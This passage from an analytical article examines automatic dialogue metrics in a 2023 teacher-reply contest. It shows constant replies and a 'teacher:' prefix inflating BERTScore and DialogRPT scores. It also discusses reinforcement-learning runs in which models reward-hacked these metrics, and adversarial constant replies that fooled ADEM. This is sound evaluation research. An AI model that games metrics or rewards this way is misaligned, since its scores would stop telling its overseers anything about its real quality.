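Zero on this scale is only a rough floor. The translation figures in the designers' note imply a baseline of 0.838 instead of 0.831, which would put "Hello" at −0.03 and the best system at 0.06. More importantly, the official baseline comes from web sentences rather than chat messages. The unrelated phrases "Who are you" and "look at the dogs" have a rescaled F1 of about 0.26, nearly three times that of the best chatbot. This is only one pair, but short unrelated texts may well tend to score above the official baseline. Ideally, the baseline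 for this experiment would come from the lessons themselves, by pairing replies with references from other conversations.

Rescaling can't change the ranking, because the program subtracts the same number from every F1 score and multiplies the result by the same positive number, about 5.9. The best system's lead over "Hello" grows from 0.015 to 0.09, but the margin of error grows by the same factor, and correlations with human ratings stay the same.

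To change the ranking, a remedy would have to act before BERTScore matches tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising the vectors by subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no single dimension dominates. They found that cosine similarities between words then agreed better with human judgements. In BERTScore, standardising could change which tokens match each other, and it might move "Hello" up or down the table.

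### Word weights, encoders and layers

BERTScore has an optional setting that might seem to solve the problem. It gives rare words more weight than common ones, using inverse document frequency (idf):

$$\text{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{\text{total number of references}}\right)$$

A word that appears in half the references gets a weight of 0.69, and a word that appears in one in a hundred gets 4.6. The software adds one to the counts so that unseen words don't break the formula. Precision and recall then become averages weighted by these values.

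Idf weighting doesn't change the precision of a one-token reply, because the weighted average of a single number is that number. The precision of "Hello" therefore stays at 0.861. The weighting could lower the recall of "Hello" if it poorly matches the rarer words in the teachers' replies, and it would change the precision of the real systems in ways that are hard to predict.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that idf weighting raised the correlation between recall and human judgement in captioning from 0.888 to 0.917. In translation it helped only slightly, and not always. Idf weighting is off by default, and Baladón and colleagues left it off. According to BERTScore's PyPI page, the weights become unreliable when there are few references.

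The choice of encoder has a much larger effect on the raw numbers. BERTScore's PyPI page lists about 130 supported models and recommends deberta-xlarge-mnli, which is not the default, for the best agreement with human ratings. Anisotropy varies between encoders and between layers of the same encoder. In Timkey and van Schijndel's experiment, random tokens had an average similarity of 0.89 in the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.40 in the tenth layer of BERT, so a score of 0.8 would be below the random average in that GPT-2 layer but twice the average in that BERT layer.

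Raw scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, so we can learn almost nothing about the best Montevideo system's replies from the large drop in its F1 between the team's own test and the contest. Rescaling each score with the right baseline makes the numbers more comparable, but different encoders may still rank the same replies differently.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues selected the best layer of each model for BERTScore using translation data from 2016. The layer that works best for comparing translations may not be the best for comparing a teacher's "ok, next one" with a chatbot's explanation of grammar.

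A space before the first word of a text can change its BERTScore. According to release notes on PyUp, a change in the underlying software stopped RoBERTa's tokenizer from adding this space, and BERTScore's agreement with human ratings dropped until its developers restored the old behaviour. The change affects one token out of many in most replies, but it affects the whole reply when that reply is "Hello".

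### Right words, wrong meaning

BERTScore can also give a high score to a reply that closely resembles the reference but is wrong. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses* gives an example from the same language lessons. Someone has plugged the charger in, the teacher says that's bad and asks what the charger must be, and the student hesitates. The reference reply is "plugged out", an unusual way of saying "unplugged". BERTScore gave 0.90 to "disconnected", which is correct, and 0.91 to "plugged in", which means the opposite.

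BERTScore's designers hoped for scores like the 0.90 for "disconnected", which BLEU would have given zero. But "plugged in" is a problem because it shares a word with the reference, and its other word, "in", occurs in much the same sentences as "out". An encoder learns from how people use words, and people use opposites in very similar ways.

BERTScore's designers, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, ran a larger test of the same kind. It included pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York", which contain the same words but mean different things. Given a random pair of true paraphrases and a random pair of false ones, BERTScore's F1 scored the true pair higher 68.5% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. This was down from 76.1% on ordinary pairs of questions, while BLEU fell from 70.7% to 52.7%. The designers reasonably conclude that BERTScore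 is more robust than the alternatives, but it still got almost a third of these comparisons wrong.

The most detailed study of such errors is Hanna and Bojar's *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore* (2021). They took German sentences with two correct English translations and one or two incorrect ones, and used one of the correct translations as the reference. BERTScore rated the other correct translation above every incorrect one 75.5% of the time, compared with 36.2% for BLEU.

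BERTScore's pass rate varied widely around this average, depending on the type of error. It passed every test in which a translator had picked the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, but only 42.9% of those on small grammatical words and 40% of those on punctuation. Guessing would do about as well on those two types, since the correct translation usually had to outscore two incorrect ones. In one item, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?", and BERTScore had to score the correct translation, "You're crazy, right?", above the incorrect "You're crazy, or?" Some categories contained very few sentences, so the individual percentages are rough.

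In their second experiment, Hanna and Bojar used the output of a translation program, a corrected version of that output, and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore rated the corrected version above the faulty one at least 97% of the time for every type of error. They then made the corrected version the reference and compared the scores of the faulty output and the independent translation. The faulty output shared most of its words with this new reference. BERTScore rated the independent translation higher no more often than chance for every type of error except untranslated words, where it did so 72.7% of the time.

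This closely resembles the situation in dialogue, where a bad reply can easily share more words with the reference than a good one does. Two correct translations of the same sentence had an average rescaled F1 of 0.587 in this experiment. But in another, Hanna and Bojar took sentences by learners of English and compared versions that still contained five mistakes with fully corrected versions by a different editor, and the average score was 0.812. Correcting all five mistakes raised it only to 0.821.

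Hanna and Bojar interpret these results as sensitivity to style, and suggest that BERTScore is better for comparing very different systems than similar ones. Baladón and colleagues observed that fine-tuned models tended to score higher on BERTScore than models given only instructions. Style might help explain this too, since fine-tuning teaches a model how these teachers type. The advice about very different systems is harder to apply to dialogue than to translation, where even a poor candidate is usually about the right subject. BERTScore ranked "Hello" in the middle of the ten trained systems, even though it was very different from all of them.

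## How DialogRPT turns Reddit votes into a score

Unlike BERTScore, DialogRPT takes the conversation as input, so it should detect a program that ignores the student. In the Montevideo experiment, its human_vs_rand score did, but its updown score ranked both constant replies highest.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the updown model to improve chatbots whose replies suited the conversation but were dull. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, they argue that a single annotator can't settle which replies are engaging, and that doing so takes something like a large collective vote. They therefore trained the model on votes from Reddit, a discussion site where users already vote on each other's comments.

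### From threads to pairs

A Reddit thread is a tree in which each comment answers the original post or another comment. The designers treat the chain of comments from the top of the thread down to some point as the context, and every comment directly below that point as a reply. They measure the reaction to a reply in three ways:

- *updown* is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.
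- *width* is the number of direct answers to the reply.
- *depth* is the length of the longest chain of comments below it.

Suppose a reply has 17 upvotes, 3 downvotes and three direct answers, and one of those answers has an answer of its own. The reply's updown is 14, its width is 3 and its depth is 2.

Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality. A dull comment in a popular forum can collect more votes than a clever one in a quiet forum, and early comments collect more than late ones. Gao and colleagues therefore trained their models on pairs of replies, to pick the one that got the stronger reaction. Both replies in a pair answer the same comment, so the popularity of the forum and the thread can't explain why one did better. They were also posted within an hour of each other, which limits the advantage of being early. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the loser of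 a pair.

This leaves some confounding. An hour is a long time in a busy thread, so the earlier reply may still have had far more readers. Early votes can also attract more votes, and pairing does not correct for this.

The paper lists a minimum gap in votes as another safeguard, since a difference of one or two votes may be chance. But Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, the documentation of the released code, states that the gap applied only to the pairs used for checking the models, not to the training pairs. If that is right, the training data contained a lot of noise.

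Even perfect pairing of replies would isolate only what Reddit users upvote. If they prefer a joke to a patient explanation, the model learns to score the joke higher.

### One loss and five kinds of pair

Each score comes from its own model, a network of the GPT-2 type with about 355 million parameters. Training starts from the weights of DialoGPT, a chatbot that had itself learned from Reddit. The network reads the context and then the reply, and a final layer turns its vector for the last token into a single number, $h(c, r)$. The published score converts this to a value between 0 and 1:

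$$s(r \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h(c,r)}}$$

For a pair with winner $r^+$ and loser $r^-$, the training loss is:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{h(c,r^+)}}{e^{h(c,r^+)} + e^{h(c,r^-)}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-(h(c,r^+) - h(c,r^-))}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies get the same $h$, 0.13 when the winner's $h$ is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2.

The right-hand form contains only the difference between the two values, so adding 5 to $h$ for every reply to a given context would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine what a score of 0.5 means, and an updown score of 0.524 is not a 52.4% chance of getting upvotes.

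The five models differ in what their pairs contain. The pairs, about 133 million in total, come from Reddit comments from 2011 and 2012.

| Score | Winner of the pair | Loser of the pair | Pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| updown | Reply with more net upvotes | Another reply to the same comment | 40.7 |
| width | Reply with more direct answers | Another reply to the same comment | 22.3 |
| depth | Reply with a longer follow-up | Another reply to the same comment | 25.1 |
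| human_vs_rand | Real reply | Random human comment from elsewhere | 40.7 |
| human_vs_mach | Highly rated human reply | Reply generated by DialoGPT | 5.3 |

The machine-written losing replies in the last row all came from one chatbot, DialoGPT, so the human_vs_mach model learned to recognise DialoGPT's replies rather than machine-written text in general. In the 2023 contest, it gave GPT-4's replies an average score of 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 it gave the human teachers' replies.

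### How well the models did in their designers' tests

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 pairs of 2013 Reddit replies per task. The updown model picked the reply with more votes 68.3% of the time. A baseline that uses only how well each word in a reply usually does got 57.1%, and one that uses only length got 53.1%. The width and depth models were right 75.2% and 69.5% of the time.

Microsoft Research's updown test used only pairs of replies to the same comment that were at least 20 votes apart and far apart in the ranking. The model still got nearly a third of these clear cases wrong.

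The human_vs_rand model scored a real reply above a random one in 84.3% of pairs. It also worked outside Reddit. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, it found the real reply among 20 candidates 62.1% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

It did much worse with replies that a chatbot had written for the same context, scoring the human reply above DialoGPT's only 41.3% of the time. Similarly, the teachers' real replies in the contest averaged 0.86 on human_vs_rand, and seven of the ten entries scored higher.

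The designers then compared the models' scores with people's preferences. For each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, five annotators chose the reply they would rather send or receive. A weighted sum of updown, width and depth agreed with the annotators 62.9% of the time. Multiplying that sum by a score for how human-like the reply was raised agreement to 79.2%.

The human-likeness score probably accounts for most of the full formula's performance. Multiplying it by width alone gave 74.9%, even though width has a negative weight in the full formula. The paper doesn't report results for human-likeness alone, so it is hard to tell how much the votes added.

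### The combined score for "Hello"

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, give the formula from the original implementation:

$$\text{final} = (\text{updown} + 0.48\,\text{depth} - 0.5\,\text{width}) \times \frac{\text{human\_vs\_rand} + \text{human\_vs\_mach}}{2}$$

The weights in the first factor match those that Gao and colleagues fitted to their annotators' choices. The second factor differs slightly from the paper. The paper describes a single human-likeness classifier trained on both random and machine-written losing replies, but the released software has two separate classifiers, and the formula averages their scores.

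Because human_vs_mach is close to 1 for almost every reply, the average can hardly fall below 0.5, so even a completely irrelevant constant reply keeps about half its score.

Baladón and colleagues didn't report depth, width or the combined score for their internal test. But depth and width nearly cancel in many cases, because they have similar weights with opposite signs and tend to rise together. For the reply "Me too!" to the comment "I love NLP!" (natural language processing), the paper gives a depth of 0.043 and a width of 0.033, which together add only 0.004. Leaving both out gives a rough combined score for the Montevideo programs:

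| Program | updown | Second factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 3B, LoRA | 0.495 | 0.949 | 0.47 |
| DialoGPT, all weights trained | 0.462 | 0.776 | 0.36 |
| Always "Cucumber" | 0.503 | 0.676 | 0.34 |
| Always "Hello" | 0.524 | 0.629 | 0.33 |

Bloom has the highest product of the twelve programs, and DialoGPT has the lowest of the ten trained systems. The two constant replies drop from the top two places on updown to the bottom two on the product, almost entirely because of the relevance score.

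The products are approximate for another reason too. DialogRPT multiplies the scores for each reply and then averages the results, while the table multiplies averages. The two calculations differ by the covariance of the factors:

$$\text{average of } XY = (\text{average of } X)(\text{average of } Y) + \text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

Suppose a program has updown scores of 0.2 and 0.8 on two passages, with second factors of 0.5 and 1. The average of the products is 0.45, but the product of the averages is 0.375. If the second factors were swapped, the average of the products would be 0.30.

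Tack and colleagues published the combined score along with its parts, so the contest results show how large the error is in practice. The shortcut gives a score between 0 and about 0.02 too high for the ten entries and the teachers' own replies, and about 0.03 too high for the three systems that the Montevideo team submitted in the development phase.

Bloom's lead of 0.13 over "Cucumber" is therefore large enough to trust, but the gap of 0.02 between "Cucumber" and DialoGPT is not, so a constant reply could have outscored one or two trained systems. The shortcut may also work less well for one-word replies, since all the published combined scores are for ordinary replies.

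### Why updown might favour a greeting

The best-supported part of the explanation is that the updown model learned very little about relevance. Each of its training pairs consists of two human replies to the same context. Both are usually relevant, so relevance rarely helps to predict which one was voted higher.

When Gao and colleagues gave the updown model a real reply and a random comment from elsewhere, it scored the real reply higher 52.6% of the time. With 5,000 test pairs, this is probably better than chance, but only slightly, so ignoring the conversation barely lowers a reply's updown score.

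That explains why "Hello" and "Cucumber" weren't at the bottom of the column, but not why they were at the top, for which there is much less evidence.

One possibility is that Reddit users like greetings. The designers listed words that tend to appear in comments with more upvotes, including "hey", "everyone" and "we". But a liking for greetings would not explain the result for "Cucumber".

The published examples are evidence against the idea that DialogRPT gives high scores to very short replies. Of five replies to "I love NLP!", "Me too!" had the lowest updown score, 0.171, and an offer of a free textbook had the highest, 0.612. In a Microsoft Research example, the reply "I'm down" to "Can we restart 2020?" scores 0.168, while a longer suggestion about going back to the beginning scores 0.431. Short replies can therefore score badly, at least when they are bland agreement on Reddit.

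The constant replies may also have scored about average while the trained systems scored low. The designers' list of words that go with fewer upvotes includes "awesome" and "wow", and their list for shorter follow-ups adds "great" and "nice". Teachers often use words like these, and so do chatbots that imitate teachers. A Reddit comment that says only "awesome" adds nothing to the discussion, but a teacher who writes it is telling the student that the answer was right. If the model gives praise low scores, a program that replies "Cucumber" can outscore one that praises the student.

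This seems the most plausible of the three explanations, but it is still a guess. It would fit the low score of "Me too!" and the higher scores of "Hello" and "Cucumber", since neither word expresses praise or agreement. An easy test would be to score a few hundred random single words against the same lessons. If most of them also beat the trained systems, the high scores of "Hello" and "Cucumber" don't depend on friendliness or on the particular word. Adding and removing words of praise in the trained systems' replies would then show whether praise lowers the score.

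A metric can avoid rewarding constant replies by design. *PMIScore* (2026) proposes measuring engagement with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how likely a reply is in this context with how likely it is in general:

$$\text{PMI}(c, r) = \log \frac{p(r \mid c)}{p(r)}$$

An unrelated reply scores zero, because the context makes it neither more nor less likely. A constant reply can score above zero in a few contexts, as "Hello" would at the start of a lesson. But its average over all contexts can't be positive:

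$$\text{average of } \log p(r \mid c) \;\le\; \log\left(\text{average of } p(r \mid c)\right) = \log p(r)$$

The inequality holds because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. It applies to exact PMI when contexts are drawn from the population that defines $p(r)$. A real metric has to estimate PMI, so estimation errors could still give a constant reply a high score. The updown loss imposes no comparable limit.

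### How the context is written

The Montevideo team's chat-log format may explain part of the updown result, since three of their systems scored about 0.11 lower on updown with the contest's format.

Neither format closely resembles what the models learned from. Microsoft Research lists a maximum of 50 tokens per training text, with the beginning of longer texts cut off. Huber, Niklaus and Handschuh (2023) report in *Enhancing Educational Dialogues* that the contest's training passages averaged about 100 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer. Many passages were therefore about twice as long as anything in DialogRPT's training data, and its behaviour on them is hard to predict.

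Speaker tags are another likely cause. Each turn in a chat log starts with "teacher:" or "student:", while Reddit comments normally have no such tags. Adding "teacher:" in front of the reply raised one contest entry's updown score from 0.40 to 0.52. Whether tags in the context have a similar effect is unknown.

Huber and colleagues also scored their own systems. The model they had submitted got an updown of 0.50, compared with 0.41 on the contest leaderboard. The leaderboard calls their entry "Untrained", so the two figures may not describe the same replies. In their tests, GPT-2 without fine-tuning scored 0.67, while the version they had trained on the lessons scored 0.59. Their models' outputs often contained speaker tags, which may have inflated both numbers.

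The format also affects how heavily the combined score penalises "Hello". The contest's settings raised human_vs_rand for the three Montevideo systems by up to 0.33. If "Hello" had lost 0.11 on updown, as those systems did, and its human_vs_rand had stayed at 0.305, the shortcut would give it 0.26, well below their 0.33 to 0.36. If its human_vs_rand had instead risen by 0.33, it would have scored about 0.33, level with the weakest of them.

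## What the metrics did to the contest's results

One entry in the 2023 contest shows how much DialogRPT's scores can depend on formatting. A Cornell University team submitted replies from GPT-4, and the leaderboard lists them twice, once as GPT-4 wrote them and once with "teacher:" in front of every reply. The leaderboard showed only each participant's best entry, so two team members presumably submitted one version each.

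### One word in front of every reply

The table gives the scores that Tack and colleagues published for the two versions, with each version's place among the ten entries.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with "teacher:" |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | 0.72 (5th) | 0.71 (7th) |
| BERTScore recall | 0.69 (4th) | 0.69 (2nd) |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.70 (6th) | 0.70 (5th) |
| updown | 0.40 (6th) | 0.52 (1st) |
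| human_vs_rand | 0.93 (4th) | 0.86 (8th) |
| human_vs_mach | 0.98 (3rd) | 0.98 (2nd) |
| Combined DialogRPT score | 0.36 (6th) | 0.47 (1st) |

BERTScore barely changed, and its small shifts are what we would expect from its formula. Adding a prefix lowers precision because the added tokens match little in the reference, but it raises recall because the reference's words have more tokens to match.

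DialogRPT's updown score rose by 30%. Its relevance score, human_vs_rand, fell, so one part of the metric did respond to the prefix in the right direction. Leaving out depth and width, the formula for the combined score gives:

$$\text{without the prefix: } 0.40 \times \frac{0.93 + 0.98}{2} = 0.38$$

$$\text{with the prefix: } 0.52 \times \frac{0.86 + 0.98}{2} = 0.48$$

These are close to the published 0.36 and 0.47. Relevance makes up only half of the second factor, so its drop of 0.07 lowered the replies' scores by less than 4%. human_vs_rand would have had to fall to about 0.49 to cancel the gain in updown.

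Tack and colleagues call this sensitivity unanticipated and cite the Cornell team's paper for it. *Assessing the efficacy of large language models in generating accurate teacher responses*, the paper they cite, never mentions the prefix, so the team's reason for adding it is unknown.

### Who got a human evaluation

The organisers averaged each entry's rank on F1 with its rank on the combined score. The prefix improved GPT-4's average from 6.0 to 3.0, almost entirely through the combined score. *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (Vasselli and Watanabe) reports that the prefix produced a five-place jump on the leaderboard. That is right for updown and for the combined score, where GPT-4 went from sixth to first, but in the overall ranking it went from sixth to third.

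The prefixed GPT-4 missed second place on a tie-break. It and ADAIO, a system built on a version of GPT-3, both had an average of 3.0, and the organisers broke ties by the average rank on the five individual scores. By the published ranks, ADAIO averaged 3.8 and the prefixed GPT-4 averaged 4.0.

Because the contest averaged ranks, which don't reflect the size of a difference, a team could gain or lose several places through differences too small to be meaningful. The entries from third to eighth place on the combined score all lay between 0.34 and 0.37, and the prefix added 0.11. On F1, the top seven entries all scored 0.70 or 0.71.

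Third place mattered because only the top three entries went to human raters. Without the prefixed version, the remaining nine entries would have ranked differently: S-ICL, a system that gave GPT-3.5 similar passages from the lessons as examples, would have been third and plain GPT-4 fifth. The raters therefore saw GPT-4's replies only because of a prefix and never saw S-ICL's, so we don't know which they would have rated higher.

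The organisers had a good reason to limit the human evaluation. They wanted three raters to compare every pair of replies, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Three systems and the real teacher make six pairs per passage. All ten entries and the teacher would have made 55, raising the total from 4,914 comparisons to 45,045. But human evaluation can correct the errors of a contest's metrics only for the systems it includes, and the others had already been eliminated on their metric scores.

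Tack and colleagues don't report whether they removed "teacher:" from the replies before showing them to raters. One of the three survey questions was which reply a teacher was more likely to have said. The label could have helped GPT-4 on that question or looked odd to raters, so GPT-4's result there is hard to interpret without knowing whether they saw it.

### The real teachers came last

The organisers recruited 298 raters through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific and gave each of them 20 comparisons. A statistical model then turned the choices into a rank from 1 to 4 for each reply to each passage. NAISTeacher, a system based on GPT-3.5, came first, followed by ADAIO and GPT-4. The human teachers came last. According to Vasselli, Vasselli and colleagues (2023), in *NAISTeacher*, the average ranks of their system and the teachers were as follows:

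| | More like a teacher | Better understanding | More helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAISTeacher | 2.16 | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Human teachers | 3.11 | 3.10 | 3.09 |

DialogRPT also gave the teachers a low combined score of 0.32, below eight of the ten entries. (Their BERTScore was a perfect 1.00 only because the metric compared their replies with themselves.) The raters also preferred the three chatbots they saw to the teachers, so ranking chatbots above experienced teachers doesn't by itself show that DialogRPT is a broken measure of teaching.

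The raters' order matches DialogRPT's if we use GPT-4's score without the prefix. The combined scores are then 0.46 for NAISTeacher, 0.37 for ADAIO, 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for the teachers. This compares only four, and the middle two are almost tied, but it is still the best evidence from the contest that DialogRPT responds to something people value. With the prefix, GPT-4 moves from third to first, and the orders no longer match.

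The human ratings may also contain construct-irrelevant variance. Some raters commented that the teachers' typos, spelling mistakes and missing capitals looked less professional, but informal typing is normal in a chatroom and doesn't make an explanation worse. The raters ranked the only replies written by teachers last, even for sounding like a teacher.

An earlier experiment on the same lessons had the opposite result. Tack and Piech, in *The AI Teacher Test*, compared the teachers with GPT-3 and with Blender, a chatbot designed for open-ended conversation. They used nearly the same survey and the same kind of statistical model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ depends on the difference between their estimated abilities:

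$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i - \alpha_j)}}$$

On helpfulness, the teachers led Blender by 0.75 and GPT-3 by 0.93, so a rater would choose the teacher's reply over Blender's about 68% of the time and over GPT-3's about 72% of the time.

Tack and colleagues suggest that the raters account for the reversal, because those in the contest all worked in education and may care more about spelling. That could be part of the explanation, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Tack and Piech selected 52 suitable passages from the lessons and excluded very short teacher replies such as "Perfect!", which would probably have lost most comparisons. The chatbots had also improved. In *The ADAIO System at the BEA-2023 Shared Task*, Adigwe and Yuan (2023) describe a prompt that asks for the same qualities as the 2022 one, such as being polite, helpful and factually correct, but they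 added five example dialogues and used a newer version of GPT-3. Better models and examples probably explain much of the change.

### Using DialogRPT to choose replies

NAISTeacher's first place needs careful interpretation because the system chose its replies using DialogRPT, one of the contest's metrics. It used GPT-3.5 with a mixture of prompts to generate several candidate replies to each passage and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those containing profanity. It then submitted the candidate with the highest combined DialogRPT score.

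Before this selection, the team's general-purpose prompts had average combined scores between 0.35 and 0.41, and the final entry scored 0.46. Picking the highest of several scores raises the average even if the scores are random, so the increase isn't evidence that the replies got better.

The win in the human evaluation is much better evidence of quality, since the team couldn't select for it directly. But it doesn't show that ranking replies with DialogRPT helped, because the raters saw only the selected replies. A version of NAISTeacher that picked a candidate at random might also have won.

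Vasselli and colleagues found that DialogRPT often preferred replies that gave the answer away. In one passage, the teacher wants a student to build a sentence about Australia's electricity from a few given words. The submitted reply contained most of the sentence and scored 0.68. Another candidate, which explained what to fix and asked the student to try again, scored 0.50. On Reddit, a complete answer is usually the more useful comment. The contest's raters may have shared this preference, since NAISTeacher's best average rank was for helpfulness.

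One of the team's prompts showed GPT-3.5 an example of a good reply and a bad one. To choose them, the team ran a simple prompt on every conversation and took the replies with the highest and lowest DialogRPT scores. The top-scoring reply, which the team's prompt labels "exceptional", corrects a student's "build" to "built", wrongly calls "built" a present-tense verb, and then changes the subject to hobbies. The lowest-scoring reply, labeled "poor", asks the student for examples of British accents that might sound posh, which seems a good question. The prompt containing these examples produced 72 of the 273 replies in the final entry, more than any other prompt.

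The top-scoring reply begins with "Great job", which is some evidence against the idea that DialogRPT gives praise low scores. The team also found no preference for longer replies. When they asked for three to five sentences in follow-up messages, the average length rose from 26 to 42 words and the combined score fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.348.

GPT-3.5 sometimes put "Teacher:" in front of a reply without being asked, and the team removed it before scoring. If they had left it in, their system would probably have favoured candidates that had it.

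Adigwe and Yuan, by contrast, trusted their own judgment over their metric. They compared versions of ADAIO on 50 passages and found almost no difference in BERTScore F1. A small GPT-3 model scored highest, at 0.844, but they found its replies incoherent or out of context most of the time. They submitted a version that scored 0.842 because its replies made the most sense to them, and it came second in the human evaluation.

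### Training on the score

Two teams went further and used reinforcement learning to train models to score well. The model writes a reply, a program computes a reward for it, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model increases the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

The Cornell team trained Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, with a reward that was half BERTScore F1 and half updown. Their paper compares the trained model with GPT-4 on validation passages from the released data and on the contest's test passages.

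| System | BERTScore, validation | BERTScore, test | DialogRPT, validation | DialogRPT, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Flan-T5 with reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

The team concludes that Flan-T5 had hacked the metrics on the validation passages and overfitted to them, but much of the drop may instead come from a difference in scoring. GPT-4's test scores in this table, 0.80 and 0.70, are far above its leaderboard scores of 0.70 and 0.36, so the team must have scored it differently from the organisers. Flan-T5's test scores are in line with those on the leaderboard. They may well have come from the organisers' scoring program, while the rest of the table came from the team's own.

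If so, we can learn almost nothing from the fall in DialogRPT from 0.71 to 0.34, because GPT-4's score also halves between the paper and the leaderboard. The change of scoring would explain only part of the fall in BERTScore, since GPT-4's score fell by 0.10 and one Montevideo system's by 0.16, while Flan-T5's fell by 0.23. Overfitting could explain the rest. The paper doesn't discuss any of this, and the contest's raters never saw Flan-T5's replies.

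The validation scores also look suspicious. Two models that the team fine-tuned without reinforcement learning got a BERTScore of 0.94. If the team used roberta-large, as it did for the reward, this rescales to about 0.64, which is higher than the 0.58 average for German-to-English translations. A chatbot seems unlikely to predict a teacher's next message that closely. The team reports removing overlaps between its training and validation passages, but some probably remained.

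Huber and colleagues, from the University of St. Gallen, used only BERTScore F1 as their reward. They left out updown because they rightly suspected that a model could hack it. They left out the other two DialogRPT scores because these were above 0.95 from early in training and had little room to rise.

The "Untrained" entry on the leaderboard is certainly theirs. They report coming seventh, with an average rank of 5.38 across all the measures, and first on a measure missing from the main table, the highest combined score of any single reply. "Untrained" also came seventh, and its seven published ranks plus that first place average 43/8, or 5.375.

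It is less clear whether the model was untrained. The paper states that the team submitted T5, a Google model with 220 million parameters, after training it with reinforcement learning. But the entry's updown score of 0.41 matches neither the trained nor the untrained T5 in the team's own tests. Removing speaker tags from the replies before submission might explain some of the gap. The entry's name could also be left over from an earlier attempt.

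The team's own test results show what the BERTScore reward did to T5 and to GPT-2, which they trained after the contest.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | updown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, before training | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| T5, after training | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, before training | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2, after training | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

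The reward was F1, but nearly all the improvement was in precision, the measure on which "Hello" beat every real system in Montevideo. T5 gained precision, lost recall and ended with the same F1 as before. The paper prints five of T5's replies, and three of them are "yes!", "ok?" and "OK!". In at least two of those cases, the real teacher had set the student a gap to fill or asked a question. All three DialogRPT scores fell during training for both models, although Huber and colleagues emphasise that their models also scored well on the metrics they hadn't trained for.

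GPT-2's replies were worse. Two of the five in the paper consist entirely of speaker tags and dots, and three begin with "student:", although the task was to write the teacher's turn. The settings may have encouraged this, since the program removed speaker tags before calculating T5's reward but not GPT-2's. The team observed that the wrong tags did little harm to the scores. This version of GPT-2 had an F1 of 0.71, level with the contest's winner, NAISTeacher.

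## Other trained metrics that reward fixed replies and copied text

Other metrics have problems similar to those of BERTScore and DialogRPT. Four years before the contest, researchers found a constant reply that outscored human replies on ADEM, one of the first metrics trained to predict people's ratings of chatbots. A later study of six other metrics found a similar fault in every one.

### ADEM and "fantastic! how are you?"

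Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, wanted a replacement for BLEU that took the conversation into account. They collected 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations, some from people and some from three chatbots, and paid crowdworkers to rate how appropriate each one was. ADEM learned to predict these ratings. A neural network turns the context, the reference reply and the reply to be scored into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{x}$, and the score is:

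$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{c}^T M \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}^T N \mathbf{x} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The matrices $M$ and $N$ are learned from the ratings, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the result to about 1 to 5. A reply scores well if its transformed vector points in the same direction as the context and reference vectors.

On new replies, ADEM's Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. Because their raters tended to prefer short replies, a source of construct-irrelevant variance, Lowe and colleagues balanced the training data to stop ADEM from using length as a shortcut.

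In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tried to fool ADEM. They took Twitter conversations whose final replies had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5, and scored each reply before and after altering or replacing it.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | Scored above the original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original human reply | 2.75 | – |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
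| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Words in random order | 2.73 | 47% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Context repeated as the reply | 3.03 | not reported |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | not reported |
| "I will do" | 2.69 | not reported |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

In the last row, "fantastic! how are you?" has an *attack success rate* of 87%, meaning that this deliberately bad reply outscored the reference reply in 87% of contexts. The other two constant replies scored slightly below the human ones, so someone who had tried only those two might have concluded that ADEM was robust to constant replies. Reversing the word order of a reply did not change the average score.

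ADEM gave nearly every reply a middling score. Human replies averaged only 2.75, and 72% of their scores were within 0.34 of that average. Sai and colleagues blame the formula, which is linear in the reply's vector, and the vectors, which lie close together. Linearity can't be the whole cause, since larger values in $M$ and $N$ would spread the scores arbitrarily far apart. Training probably contributed, because it minimised squared error on ratings that each came from a single person, which favours middling predictions when ratings are uncertain. If a reply is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5, predicting 3 always gives a squared error of 4, while predicting 5 gives either 0 or 16, an average of 8.

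The formula does help to explain the constant reply. If every reply has the same vector $\mathbf{k}$, the average score over a whole test set is:

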